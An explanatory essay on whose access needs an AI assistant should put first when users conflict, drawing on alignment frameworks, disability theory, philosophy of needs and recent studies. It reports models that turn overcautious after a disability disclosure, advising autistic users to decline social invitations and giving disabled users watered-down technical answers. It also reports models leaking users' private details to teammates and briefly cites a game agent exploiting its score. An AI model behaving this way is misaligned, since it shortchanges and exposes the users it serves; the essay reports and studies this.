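# Whose needs an AI system should put first when its users' needs conflict

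## The question and the background it needs

AI systems often serve several people at once, and those people's needs can conflict. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant in its meetings to give short updates on who has the floor, what the group has just agreed, and which item comes next. The assistant can speak these updates, post them as moving text on a shared screen, or stay silent. One participant is blind and misses whatever happens on the whiteboard. Another is deaf and misses whatever people say. A third is so easily distracted that spoken updates or moving text would make them lose the discussion altogether. Speech would help only the blind participant, text would help only the deaf participant, and the third can follow the meeting only if the assistant stays silent.

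Suppose the room has no earphones or second screen, either of which might solve the problem. Whose needs should the assistant put first? Each participant has an access need, which is something a person requires to take part in an activity, not just something they would like. These needs create an access conflict, because meeting one person's need makes the activity harder or impossible for someone else. The same question comes up on a larger scale when a chatbot's frank answer about medicine doses helps most people who ask but endangers a few.

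### Users, deployers and everyone else

The people in the room are the assistant's users. The company that installed it and wrote its standing instructions is the deployer. Other people never use the assistant but are still affected by it, such as a colleague who hears every spoken update through a thin wall.

AI companies make similar distinctions under other names. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, a "developer" is a customer who builds on those models and a "user" is whoever uses the resulting product. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, calls the deployer an "operator". It also distinguishes the people Claude acts for, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests Claude should only consider. When Claude translates for one party to a conversation, it doesn't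 take instructions from the other party, but it should still be honest and considerate towards them.

"Serve the user" is a sensible instruction when there is one user, but the meeting has three, and each needs something different. The usual rules for ranking instructions do not resolve the conflict. Under the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's own rules override the developer's instructions, the developer's override the user's, and the later of two instructions with equal authority overrides the earlier. This last rule works well when one person changes their mind. If several users disagreed, however, the assistant would have to follow whoever spoke last, and it would switch between speech and text with every complaint.

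The company deploying the assistant could order it to speak every update. That would settle what the assistant does, but the company may have chosen badly. Anthropic tells Claude to side with the operator in most genuine conflicts with a user, except when the operator's instructions would harm users or keep them from help they urgently need. Operators may limit what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. It is hard to say whether a speech-only rule crosses that line, because it looks like an ordinary product setting to the company but excludes the deaf participant from the meeting. Anthropic also considers an operator who asks for formal English and a user who writes in French, and suggests that Claude might reply formally in both languages. Giving both versions is easy in writing, but in the meeting, using speech and moving text together would reach the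 blind and deaf participants while giving the easily distracted one two interruptions at a time.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want or as they should, as a relation between four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for instance the user at the expense of society. Gabriel and colleagues warn that non-users are likely to lose out when the harm to them is thinly spread. This framework helps with the colleague behind the wall. It helps less with the three people in the room, who are all users, and it depends heavily on what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and colleagues think intuition will often be enough to judge that, but that the answer ultimately depends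 on wider principles of justice and rights.

### What to align with, and with whom

It helps to know what an assistant would aim to follow for a single user before asking how much each of several users' needs should count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets.

The simplest target is for the assistant to follow its user's instructions, but it can take them too literally. Gabriel recalls an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by circling for points without ever finishing the race. Expressed intentions, meaning what the user has in mind when giving the instruction, are a better target. A deaf participant who types "show me everything" does not want to see every email in the company. Yet intentions can be bad or rest on bad information, and a fast system will meet situations about which its user has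 formed no intention.

A system could instead track revealed preferences, which it infers from what people do. Behaviour is plentiful, and nobody has to spell out what they want. But Gabriel raises objections that are important for disabled users. Many different goals can explain the same behaviour. Behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so it reveals little about emergencies. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and some of their preferences concern how other people should live. Gabriel also draws on the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation. If a deaf employee has stopped complaining after years of meetings without captions, such a system would infer that they are satisfied.

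Informed preferences are what a person would want if they were rational and knew the facts, so they filter out mistakes. But nobody can observe them directly, so someone has to decide how to correct the preferences that people actually show. A well-informed person can also still want to hurt others. Gabriel's fifth target is interests, or well-being, which means what is objectively good for a person, including health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. People agree on much of that list, but stealing might be in someone's interest even though they aren't entitled to do it. And even with a full account of each person's interests, someone would still have to decide how to trade one person's against another's.

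The remaining target is values, meaning that the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can combine the others, for example by letting users direct the assistant within limits that protect everyone's interests. His candidate principles include an ethic of virtue, an ethic of mutual recognition, and the aggregate interest of everyone, weighted to give priority to the worst off. He thinks the two main difficulties are choosing among them and deciding who has the right to choose.

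In practice, developers aim for several of these targets at once. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and long-term wellbeing in the same reply.

Gabriel worked through the six targets mainly for one person with one agent. Picking a target does not settle whose instructions or interests should count. The meeting involves three sets of intentions and interests. Only the values target addresses how to choose between people, and it requires a principle that someone still has to supply. Research has often skipped the question. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and found that many referred to aligning AI with humans in general, without specifying any group. Gabriel and colleagues similarly object that the popular formula that assistants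 should be helpful, honest and harmless does not resolve cases where helping one person harms another. They also doubt that weighing benefits against harms is always the right way to resolve these cases, since people may have rights that a larger total of benefits does not override.

### Disability and access

Most arguments about who should adapt to whom draw on two accounts of disability. The medical model attributes disabled people's disadvantages mainly to their bodies and minds. On this model, the deaf participant misses a spoken update because they cannot hear, and the suggested remedy is treatment, or compensation where treatment is impractical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry, people rarely defend this model outright, but health professionals and philosophers tend to assume it when they underestimate how much a person's surroundings contribute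 to these disadvantages.

On the social model, the deaf participant misses the update because the assistant gave it only in speech. The model uses "impairment" for the bodily or mental characteristic and "disability" for the exclusion that society adds to it. The Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, a British campaign group, wrote in 1976 that "it is society which disables physically impaired people." Some versions of the model stress discrimination and call for civil rights law, while others stress a mismatch between human variety and a world built for a narrow range of people, and call for rebuilding that world. Critics reply that strong versions understate the disadvantages that come from impairment itself. Defenders answer that the model only reserves the word "disability" for the social part, and Livesley (2025), in *Disability as Subordination*, also finds that it commits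 its adherents to less than people often think. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* takes a middle position, treating disability as the result of the interaction between people with impairments and the barriers around them.

Neither model readily gives an answer for the meeting. The social model favors changing the surroundings, but here each change that lets one person take part excludes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point that explaining a disadvantage does not settle who should bear the burden of removing it. Deciding that requires moral judgments about responsibility, respect and justice.

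Universal design aims to prevent barriers before anyone meets them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities defines it as designing products, environments, programmes and services that all people can use, "to the greatest extent possible", without adaptation or specialised design. The definition still allows for assistive devices where particular groups need them. An assistant that could produce every update as speech, still text or braille from the day it shipped would be a fair example. Accessibility duties in international law rest on similar thinking. *General comment No. 2* (2014), by the UN committee that monitors the convention, calls accessibility a precondition for disabled people to participate fully and equally in society. The committee says that states owe accessibility to groups before any individual asks for it, and cannot use the burden of providing it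 as an excuse. Designers still have to make assumptions about who the users will be, and the committee accepts that standards can miss people with rare impairments.

An accommodation is a change to a setting, product or rule that lets a particular disabled person take part, such as switching the assistant to text because a deaf colleague has joined the team. The duty applies from the moment an individual needs the change, according to a legal passage that the Carter Center reproduces. Under the United Nations convention, denying a reasonable accommodation counts as discrimination, and an accommodation is reasonable only if it does not impose "a disproportionate or undue burden". In the meeting, part of that burden would fall on another participant who also has an access need, although people usually think of it as a financial cost to the employer.

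### How a model learns from ratings

Developers teach many assistants how to behave through preference training, the best-known form of which is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. The developer uses many such judgments to train a separate reward model, which scores answers so that those raters preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. Raters need not see any of these new answers, so a limited number of human judgments can shape behaviour on requests that no rater ever read. In a common variant, another AI model makes the comparisons, following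 written principles.

Suppose a hundred raters in this process compare an assistant that speaks its updates during the meeting with one that stays silent. Ninety can see and hear, and find the voice a mild nuisance. The other ten are blind and could not follow the meeting without it. Unless the training data include who is in the room, the reward model will learn to score silence higher, and the assistant will learn to keep quiet. This happens even though every rater answers honestly, because the process does not record that the voice only slightly annoys ninety people while silence shuts ten out.

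Gabriel and colleagues worry that raters' preferences may determine how a model treats people quite unlike the raters, and that pooling the ratings can let the majority's view override the others. They add that the principles developers use in this kind of training often come from private decisions that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Three questions to keep apart

What the company and its assistant owe each person in the room is a moral question, and partly a legal one. We can't answer it from records of what people choose because, as Gabriel argues, people's existing choices and beliefs may be mistaken.

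Even if everyone agreed that the person who stands to lose most should come first, an assistant would still have to work out who that is from ratings, requests and behaviour that may be poor guides. The technical question of how a system could learn whose needs to put first also depends on the moral question of whose needs should come first. Gabriel doubts that engineers can perfect a method first and then add whatever values they like. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total, which fits well with utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most happiness overall. It is less obvious how to use it to build in rights that no total may override. A developer who picks a training method may therefore unknowingly take a side on what people owe each other.

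It also matters who makes the decision. If the company settled the question about its meetings without asking anyone, the deaf participant could fairly object to having had no say, even if the answer was defensible. The United Nations convention requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, on decisions that concern them. But for an AI assistant, the developer that trained it and the company that switched it on make many of those decisions.

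## When needs conflict and when each user can be served separately

A few pairs of earphones would end the dispute in the meeting, so whether an access conflict exists depends on the available options as well as on what people need. An access conflict exists when every available option that meets one person's access need makes the activity impossible for someone else, or harder for them than if that need went unmet.

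By this test, the blind participant's needs do not conflict with the deaf participant's, because the assistant could speak its updates and show them as text at the same time. Each of them does have needs that conflict with those of the participant who is easily distracted. An access conflict requires that someone lose some ability to take part, though that person need not be disabled. If a colleague only finds the voice irritating, that may matter, but it is not an access conflict.

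Conflicts often arise from someone's earlier decision about which options to provide, such as a decision not to buy earphones. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Designing for Collective Access*, criticise the common phrase "conflicting access needs" on similar grounds. They think it makes people's bodies look like the problem and draws attention away from the tools, budgets and hierarchies that produced the conflict. This is a fair criticism of whoever equipped the room, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to run this afternoon's meeting with the equipment already there.

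### Where conflicts come from

Some conflicts come from scarcity. If a company employs one sign-language interpreter and two deaf employees have separate meetings at the same time, one of them will have no interpreter. Other conflicts arise because everyone receives the same output, as with the volume of a station announcement.

A feature can also help one person and hinder another. Tang and Piper cite research on visual cues in group work, which deaf people may rely on but which distract some neurodivergent colleagues, such as those with autism or ADHD. These cues cause a conflict only if the software shows them to everybody.

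Sometimes one person's needs conflict. A deaf participant who is also easily distracted needs the text but cannot concentrate while it moves. The assistant can't meet both needs, but this is not strictly an access conflict, because nobody else is involved and the participant can decide which difficulty to live with.

*Not every accommodation is a curb cut effect*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts accommodations by how they affect everyone else. Curb cuts are the small ramps where a pavement meets the road. Cities built them for wheelchair users, but they also help people with suitcases, so nobody has to choose between the two groups. According to *How AI tools can redefine universal design to increase accessibility* (Croak and Sepah, 2026), AI voice interfaces built for blind users also help sighted people who are busy with something else.

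Reserved parking spaces are different because space near the entrance is limited. In the post's example, a reserved space makes another driver walk 20 seconds longer and saves a disabled driver five minutes of painful limping. According to the post, this probably raises total welfare, though the result depends on how many drivers of each kind turn up. A chatbot with a few human staff behind it raises the same problem. If the company reserves those staff for people who cannot use the chatbot, everyone else waits longer.

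Braille on a sign helps blind readers, and sighted people barely notice it. AI can often help one user with similarly little effect on others. Croak and Sepah describe a prototype video player that lets a blind viewer ask what a character is wearing, and a viewer with earphones could do this without disturbing anyone.

Pre-peeled oranges in plastic boxes are a great help to people with arthritis, but they would be wasteful as the normal way to sell fruit. Whole Foods withdrew them after people mocked the packaging. The post advises discouraging the general habit without questioning individuals, since an onlooker can't tell who needs the box. AI writing tools may be similar. They can let a student with severe dyslexia hand in an essay, but if the whole class uses them, the essay no longer measures how well anyone writes.

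Finally, two accommodations can conflict with each other, as in the meeting assistant example. The post's examples include announcements that are loud enough for people with hearing loss but painful for people with sensitive hearing. Another is a professor who struggled with written information and removed all the words from his slides, which made them harder to use for students who learn best from text. The post expresses hope for clever solutions, such as clearer loudspeakers or a separate text version of the slides. Many such solutions give each person something different.

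### The case for adapting to everyone

AI makes it much cheaper to give each person something different. Nielsen (2024) argued in *Accessibility Has Failed* that companies could never afford to test designs with every kind of disabled user, and that blind people get a poor experience when a screen reader (software that reads a screen aloud) turns a two-dimensional page into a stream of words. He predicted that within about five years AI would generate a new interface for each person at each visit. Google has since built prototypes along these lines. Croak and Sepah describe one in which a central AI agent assigns tasks to specialised agents, including one that summarises documents and another that adjusts settings such as text size.

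*Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, a blog post that collects some accessibility specialists' replies to Nielsen's proposal, objected that there was no evidence that users wanted such interfaces or that the technology could produce them. The second objection looks weaker now, but the first still has some force because Croak and Sepah describe design sessions with disabled people without giving measurements.

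Neither Nielsen nor Google concludes that systems no longer need priorities between users, but it is a tempting next step. The argument would run as follows:

1. The system can give each user a separate output.
2. The system knows, or can find out, what each user needs.
3. Adapting to one user costs the others nothing.
4. Users can safely reveal their needs.
5. Therefore the system can meet everyone's access needs at once, and never has to put anyone first.

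The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, and in some settings they are.

### Can the system split its output?

On personal devices, an AI system can usually serve each user separately, and people's needs vary so much that there is good reason to do so. In *Towards softerware*, Elavsky, Vindedal and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard of charts about American energy use, checked it against accessibility standards, and then let nine blind and low-vision accessibility professionals customise it. No two chose the same settings. Of two participants with night blindness, one wished that everything used dark mode (light text on a dark background), and the other found dark mode "virtually impossible" to use. A single version would shut one of them out, and grouping users by diagnosis wouldn't help because both have the same condition. Giving each of them their own version removes the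 conflict.

Serving each user separately does not work for things that people do together. A conversation has one pace for everyone. If one participant needs long pauses to take in what people say and another loses track during pauses, private captions will not settle how fast everyone should talk. Elavsky (2023) adds in *Option-Driven Design* that people who use a technology together may work out such frictions among themselves, and that the system is sometimes the wrong place to resolve them.

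### Does it know who needs what?

A system can try to detect needs from behaviour, or it can rely on what users tell it. Elavsky points out that many devices cannot sense how a person is using them. Web standards also hide which input devices people use, because revealing them would expose who uses assistive technology. An automatic change can also create a new barrier that the user never agreed to.

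Telling the system about a disability does not solve the problem either, because a diagnosis is a poor guide to what a particular person wants. For *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six language models to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day. They built the dilemmas around 12 stereotypes of autistic people and compared the advice users got when they mentioned being autistic with the advice they got when they didn't.

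The disclosure significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, mostly towards caution. Averaged across models, it made them about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most: with the disclosure, it advised the user to decline in 74.4% of cases, compared with 15.5% without it. All six models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

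The change may not have been a mistake, since some autistic people do want permission to stay at home. The 11 autistic adults Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the cautious advice. Some found it affirming, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from having their social needs met. A model can't predict which reaction a user will have if its only information is that the user is autistic.

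### Does adapting to one person cost the others anything?

Tang and Piper spent six months with a water-sports organisation in Southern California that had largely given each group its own tool. It began as a small group of blind and low-vision paddlers, and most of them liked text messages. As it grew, group texts overlapped and nobody could find old information, so staff tried Slack, a workplace chat program. The youth team chose TeamSnap, an app for managing sports teams, which worked well for them because all the members and their parents were sighted. A blind athlete who had used TeamSnap at another club found its separate pages hard to read. The adult team settled on WhatsApp as a compromise.

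Each choice made sense for the team concerned, but together they split up the organisation's communication, and people had to do a lot of work to piece it back together. At one meeting, Tang and Piper watched the director and three coaches each copy the website's calendar onto their own devices. The move to WhatsApp also required a blind athlete to install the app, fill in a long questionnaire and enter invitation codes.

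AI could take over much of this work, for instance by passing on each message in the form its recipient prefers. *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating* (2026), a framework for AI in teams of people with different abilities, proposes that AI manage handoffs and keep track of who is doing what. It also acknowledges that a different process is needed when people's interests conflict and changing one's practice is a real burden. For example, if one paddler needs the whole crew to slow down, an assistant can explain this tactfully to the others, but they will still have to slow down.

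### Is it safe to tell the system?

A user who reveals a need might get a worse answer as a result. Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, tested whether models give less technical answers to people who mention a disability. They assembled 500 questions up to graduate level, 50 from each of ten subjects including physics, law and art. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered each question with no mention of disability and again after each of 26 disclosures, giving 65,000 pairs of answers. Ten of the disclosures were one-line statements, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." The other 16 came up in an earlier exchange, for example when the user asked for help with a screen reader's settings.

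The main measure, called EARS, runs from 0 to 1 and scores how much technical content the answer after a disclosure loses compared with the answer without one:

$$\text{EARS} = 0.45F + 0.30C + 0.15J + 0.10R$$

Here $F$ is the proportional drop in mathematical notation, $C$ is the weighted share of technically rigorous sentences that have no close match in the other answer, $J$ is the drop in specialist vocabulary, and $R$ is the drop in connecting words such as "therefore". A separate score, $P$, measures any shift towards a patronising style, including extra analogies and unrequested offers to adjust the level. The Infantilization Bias Index combines the two:

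$$\text{IBI} = 0.60\,\text{EARS} + 0.40P$$

One pair of answers had a high score of 0.68 on the combined index. In both cases, the user asked the AI system to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. Without a disclosure, it derived the equation step by step. When the user had first asked about screen-reader settings, it gave no equations and compared an option to an insurance policy. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so a blind user might need a different format but not less mathematics.

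Across all pairs, EARS averaged 0.340 (95% confidence interval 0.301 to 0.387) and the combined index averaged 0.229 (0.204 to 0.259). Physics scored highest on the combined index (0.348) and medicine lowest (0.126). Most of the measured change was in content, and the style score averaged only 0.062. Among the models, Gemma scored highest on the combined index (0.263) and GPT-OSS lowest (0.160).

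These averages probably overstate the effect. No part of EARS can fall below zero, so an answer that gains technical content cannot offset one that loses it. Models also word their answers differently each time, so two answers to the same question would usually score above zero even if neither followed a disclosure. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence of an effect, and a comparison with pairs of undisclosed answers would be more informative. Cognitive disabilities and sensory or motor ones also produced almost the same loss of content, as random variation between answers would. The difference was only 0.013, which could easily be chance, though Upadhyay and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory. The 16 longer disclosures have a further problem, because the undisclosed questions had no earlier exchange, not even a neutral one.

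Two other results are better evidence because they could have gone either way. The reading level of the answers fell by an average of 0.855 of a school grade (0.534 to 1.208). When 100 people with relevant backgrounds judged 300 pairs of answers, they preferred the answer given without the disclosure 82.4% of the time. So some of the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Upadhyay and colleagues also found high-scoring answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. But they tested these models only on 66 combinations of question and disclosure, chosen because the open-weight models had done badly on them, so this test does not show how often the problem occurs.

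If the effect is real, disabled users have to ask again for the full answer, hide their disability, or accept a less complete answer. Upadhyay and colleagues call this an "inclusion tax".

An AI system can also pass on what users tell it to other people. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, built 265 workplace scenarios in which a team shares one AI system. For each fact, they recorded whether the task required it and which users were entitled to know it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an assistant may need to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that they have a medical appointment. A system could complete every task without revealing anything improper, but even leading models did not do so reliably. Giving each user a separate agent with access only to that user's data reduced the leaks considerably, largely because the agents shared less information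 overall. The separate agents also did the tasks less well.

Gupta and colleagues found that models were more likely to pass on information they shouldn't share when it looked relevant to the task than when it was plainly irrelevant. This is a risk for people with access needs, because a diagnosis often looks relevant. An assistant booking a quiet room needs to know only that the room must be quiet, but it could easily tell the whole team about the diagnosis behind the request.

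### Automatic adaptation or settings

Users can avoid some of these risks if they make the changes themselves. In what Elavsky calls option-driven design, the system offers settings, the user chooses among them, and the choices persist. The alternative is ability-based design, in which the system senses what a user can do and adapts automatically. The system does the work when adaptation is automatic, but settings require work from both developers and users. Developers have to build a system that can change, and users have to discover that it can, find the right option and understand what it does.

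Whether adjusting settings is worth a user's time depends on how long they will use the product. Elavsky thinks it is often worthwhile for an operating system someone uses all day, especially if every program inherits the settings, but rarely for a website they visit once. He is scathing about "overlays", add-on menus that website owners buy to make their pages accessible, because disabled visitors have to choose the same contrast and text size again on each new site. He also thinks that offering options does not excuse a product that was inaccessible to begin with.

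Elavsky and colleagues use "softerware" to mean software that users can reshape more easily than usual without programming it. They organised the options around complaints such as "I can't read this text", which produced 195 categories containing 774 choices. That was far too many for anyone to work through, so they showed the nine participants 33 categories with 137 choices. All nine wanted the system to remember their settings, and eight said the menu would not be worth the effort if they had to use it for every chart. Most of the screen-reader users found the menu itself cumbersome. The participants were accessibility professionals, so other users would probably find it harder to use.

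An AI system could sensibly suggest a change, let the user accept or refuse it, and have the device save the answer. One blind participant wanted to say "keep it short" while listening to a chart, a request that a language model could easily handle. Settings can also be more discreet than a conversation. A request for larger text reveals less than a diagnosis does, and the device can enlarge the text after the model has written its answer, without the request reaching the model. A user who types that they use a screen reader does disclose this to the model, and a remark of that kind preceded the simplified Black–Scholes answer.

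### Which conflicts remain

Personalisation removes conflicts over features that each user can set separately, such as dark mode, text size, captions and description length. A developer who ships one fixed version of these creates an avoidable conflict, and shouldn't be asking whose need comes first.

Serving each user separately does not remove the conflict when people share a room with one loudspeaker, or when they need a conversation to move at different speeds. It also does not provide more interpreters or more staff behind the chatbot, although it may help direct the existing ones to the people who need them. Conflicts also remain wherever one person's adaptation makes work for others or slows them down.

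Other conflicts remain because the system lacks information about its users. Developers can train a model to treat groups differently, but this only helps if the model can identify a user's group. Some users will not disclose a disability, and they have reason not to, given the evidence on simplified answers and leaks. The system then has to follow one rule for everyone it cannot tell apart.

Even a system that adapts perfectly needs default settings, which everyone gets until they change them. One blind participant in the softerware study, who almost never changes the defaults on his assistive technology, wanted short chart descriptions to avoid being overwhelmed. Another blind participant wanted long ones because, for data, "more information is better than less." Both wanted a good default, and whoever sets it has to choose between their preferences.

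## What makes a claim a need rather than a preference

The blind participant who wanted short chart descriptions has an access need if he loses track of long ones altogether, and a preference if he just likes brevity. The device would store the same setting in both cases, so the setting can't be used to tell them apart.

A system that treats every request as a preference can only weigh requests by how many people make them and how hard they push. Counting people favours large groups, so ninety mildly annoyed raters could outvote ten blind ones. If the system goes by insistence, it favours whoever complains most, which could easily be the colleague who hates the assistant's voice rather than the blind colleague who politely asked for it once.

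Giving needs more weight than preferences would protect the blind colleague. It would also give everyone a reason to describe their preferences as needs, so the system must be able to tell the two apart.

### What a person must have

In ordinary speech, people can need almost anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, many needs are instrumental, meaning that someone needs a thing for some purpose and the need matters only as much as the purpose does. For example, an arsonist's need for a match gives no one a reason to provide it. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that all needs are instrumental and that the interesting questions are always about the purposes.

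The philosopher David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, meaning that a person must have certain things to avoid harm. Avoiding harm is part of what "need" means here, so it would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Wiggins distinguishes how bad the harm would be from how urgent it is to prevent it. He calls a need entrenched if it is hard to modify, and substitutable if something else would do. In his view, the needs that matter morally are bad to leave unmet, entrenched and barely substitutable.

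Suppose the deaf participant asks for moving text in a meeting about redundancies. Missing the discussion could do serious harm, and the deafness is entrenched. But text that doesn't move, or an interpreter, might work just as well. The participant needs a way to follow the discussion, and moving text is a "satisfier" of that need, in the encyclopedia's term. Two people's requests can therefore be incompatible even when their needs are not.

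An access need looks instrumental, because a person requires it to take part in something. How much it matters depends partly on the activity. Missing a job interview usually does more harm than missing a television comedy. But small exclusions can add up. David Miller, whose account the encyclopedia also describes, thinks a person is harmed when they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. Missing one comedy wouldn't do that, but being shut out of most of what friends and colleagues do together might.

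Miller's account also helps answer the suspicion that needs are only desires that society has come to expect people to satisfy. Many people now call internet access and central heating needs, though both were once luxuries. This change is less arbitrary than it looks, because what people require depends on their circumstances. When a company moves its meetings online, for example, its deaf employees need video captions, even if nobody regards captions as a need.

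Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, argues that Wiggins's account is inadequate and that a person needs something when the quality of their life, or its expected quality, depends on it in a certain way. Including expected quality suits an AI system because the system will rarely be certain what would happen to a user without a particular setting.

Needs do not always outrank preferences, even when "need" is well defined. James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment, although only the equipment meets a need. It would be odd to insist on the equipment. This is a good reason for an AI system not to overrule a deaf user who turns off captions because they spoil the film. But the example doesn't show that one person's preference may take priority over another person's need, because the scholars give up only their own exercise, and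 it would be unfair to remove someone else's ramp to fund the library.

### Expensive tastes

Harm alone does not separate needs from preferences, because some people are miserable without luxuries. In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines a wealthy father writing his will. One of his children is blind, and another is a playboy with expensive tastes. If the father wants all his children to have equal welfare, he should leave these two more money than the others. Most people would accept this for the blind child but not for the playboy.

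Dworkin proposes equalising resources instead of welfare. He counts physical and mental powers as resources, so a blind child still has a claim to more, but he would not compensate people for their tastes.

Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, would draw the line elsewhere, according to whether people could have avoided their disadvantage or could overcome it now. Like Dworkin, he would not subsidise the tastes of Louis, a character who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs, but only because Louis chose to acquire them. Cohen would subsidise photography for Paul, who loves it but can't afford it, and who can't help hating fishing, which he can afford. Dworkin would not. On Cohen's view, a colleague who can't help finding the assistant's voice unbearable may have some claim to silence, even without a diagnosis.

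Cohen also discusses Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who is happier than most people. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, so a disabled person's claim to help doesn't depend on being unhappy. Another of Cohen's examples is a man who moves his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards. Cohen thinks he should receive expensive medicine for the pain. An AI system that checks only whether users can finish a task would overlook users who can finish it but suffer as a result.

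Strength of desire seems a poor measure of need, because other people give some strong desires little weight. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) describes someone who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to their god. He holds that others have less reason to help with the monument than with food, even if the builder cares equally about both. He thinks we judge urgency by objective standards, not by people's preferences, though he admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular.

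### One television and two processing differences

In the cases above, it is fairly clear who has the need. *Neurodiversity and the Ethics of Access* (Gorman, 2023) describes a harder case from Gorman's own marriage. Gorman's spouse is autistic and hears speech as a jumble that they must untangle to understand. They can follow television without subtitles, but following it is hard work when there is background music or an unfamiliar speaker.

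Gorman finds subtitles so distracting that Gorman would usually rather not watch television than watch it with subtitles. For a long time this looked like a matter of taste. Then Gorman learned that the cause was ventral simultanagnosia, a difference in visual processing. People with it can see several objects at once but can identify only one at a time in a complex scene. Subtitles draw Gorman's eyes, so Gorman misses what is happening in the picture.

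The diagnosis seemed to Gorman to give the aversion more moral weight, even though the aversion was no stronger than before. It also left the couple, who shared one screen, with two competing needs and no obvious way to choose between them.

On a strict definition, neither of them has an access need here, because each can watch television with the other's setting. Gorman is mainly interested in cases like this, where people can take part but only with a struggle that some change would remove. A strict definition seems wrong for these cases. Someone who spends a whole meeting suppressing tics or forcing eye contact is present, but the effort may leave them little attention for the discussion, and they may suffer from it afterwards. "Taking part" should therefore mean taking part without a heavy burden that others don't face, which makes access needs a matter of degree.

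Gorman considers five approaches and finds none fully satisfactory. Four are tests of whose claim is weightier, and the fifth is an attempt at fairness over a series of decisions.

### Strength of preference

One could deny that needs are a special kind of claim and treat an access need as just a preference, so that the stronger preference wins. The subtitles would then stay off both before and after the diagnosis. The one real advantage Gorman sees is that this approach probably keeps the most people involved, because people with strong preferences are the most likely to stay away if they don't get what they want.

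The approach still gives neurodivergent people's requests some extra weight, to correct for other people's tendency to underestimate them. One cause is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, which is giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. Others often see neurodivergent people as unstable, or as unreliable even about their own experience. People who expect not to be believed also tend to play down their needs.

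Another cause is what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, where people lack the shared concepts to explain what is happening to them. Gorman adds that the available words can mislead. If adults call an autistic child's frustration a "meltdown", the reaction sounds out of proportion to what caused it.

But suppose everyone knew exactly how strong each preference was, and the strongest always won. Some people have very strong preferences about everything, so a neurodivergent employee who shared an office with one of them would never have their needs met. Losing once may be acceptable, but a rule that makes the employee lose every time is hard to defend.

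People also stop asking. Gorman uses Annika Konrad's term "access fatigue" for the exhaustion of constantly having to help others provide access, which can sometimes make access seem not worth the effort. After enough of this, a person may want the change less. Others come to believe they ought to cope, or become depressed and want everything less. Correcting for disbelief doesn't help them, because their preferences really have weakened. The approach therefore gives the least to the people most worn down by past refusals.

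Gorman suggests a possible fix, which is to ask what people would want if they fully understood their own oppression. This has the same problem as Gabriel's informed preferences, because someone else has to work out what those people would want.

### Suffering

Gorman's next approach separates needs from preferences by the suffering involved. Missing out on an ordinary preference is disappointing, but enduring an unsuitable environment can be painful. The approach then ranks two needs by how much suffering meeting each one would remove. It gives people with access needs a better explanation of why their requests are more than preferences.

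Different kinds of suffering are hard to compare. Gorman asks how anyone could measure one person's distress under fluorescent lights against another's difficulty in seeing an image when the lights are dim. If the most severe problem always took priority, someone with a severe problem in one setting would win over someone with moderate problems everywhere, even if the moderate problems added up to more. And if two people's difficulties are nearly equal, it seems unfair for the one who suffers slightly more to win every time.

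In the subtitles case, Gorman's spouse has had to piece together half-heard speech for so long that it may no longer feel like suffering. Subtitles feel worse to Gorman because they are an unfamiliar frustration, as Gorman's visual difference rarely causes trouble elsewhere. Ranking by felt suffering would favour Gorman, partly because the spouse is more used to going without. As with Tiny Tim, being able to bear a disadvantage cheerfully doesn't seem to cancel a person's claim.

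Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to poor circumstances "adaptive preferences". The idea is risky in discussions of disability, because it gives people an easy excuse to ignore disabled people who say their lives are going well. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, tries to avoid this mistake without taking all reported satisfaction at face value. She distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from those that are a poor guide to just policy, and counts only the first kind as irrational.

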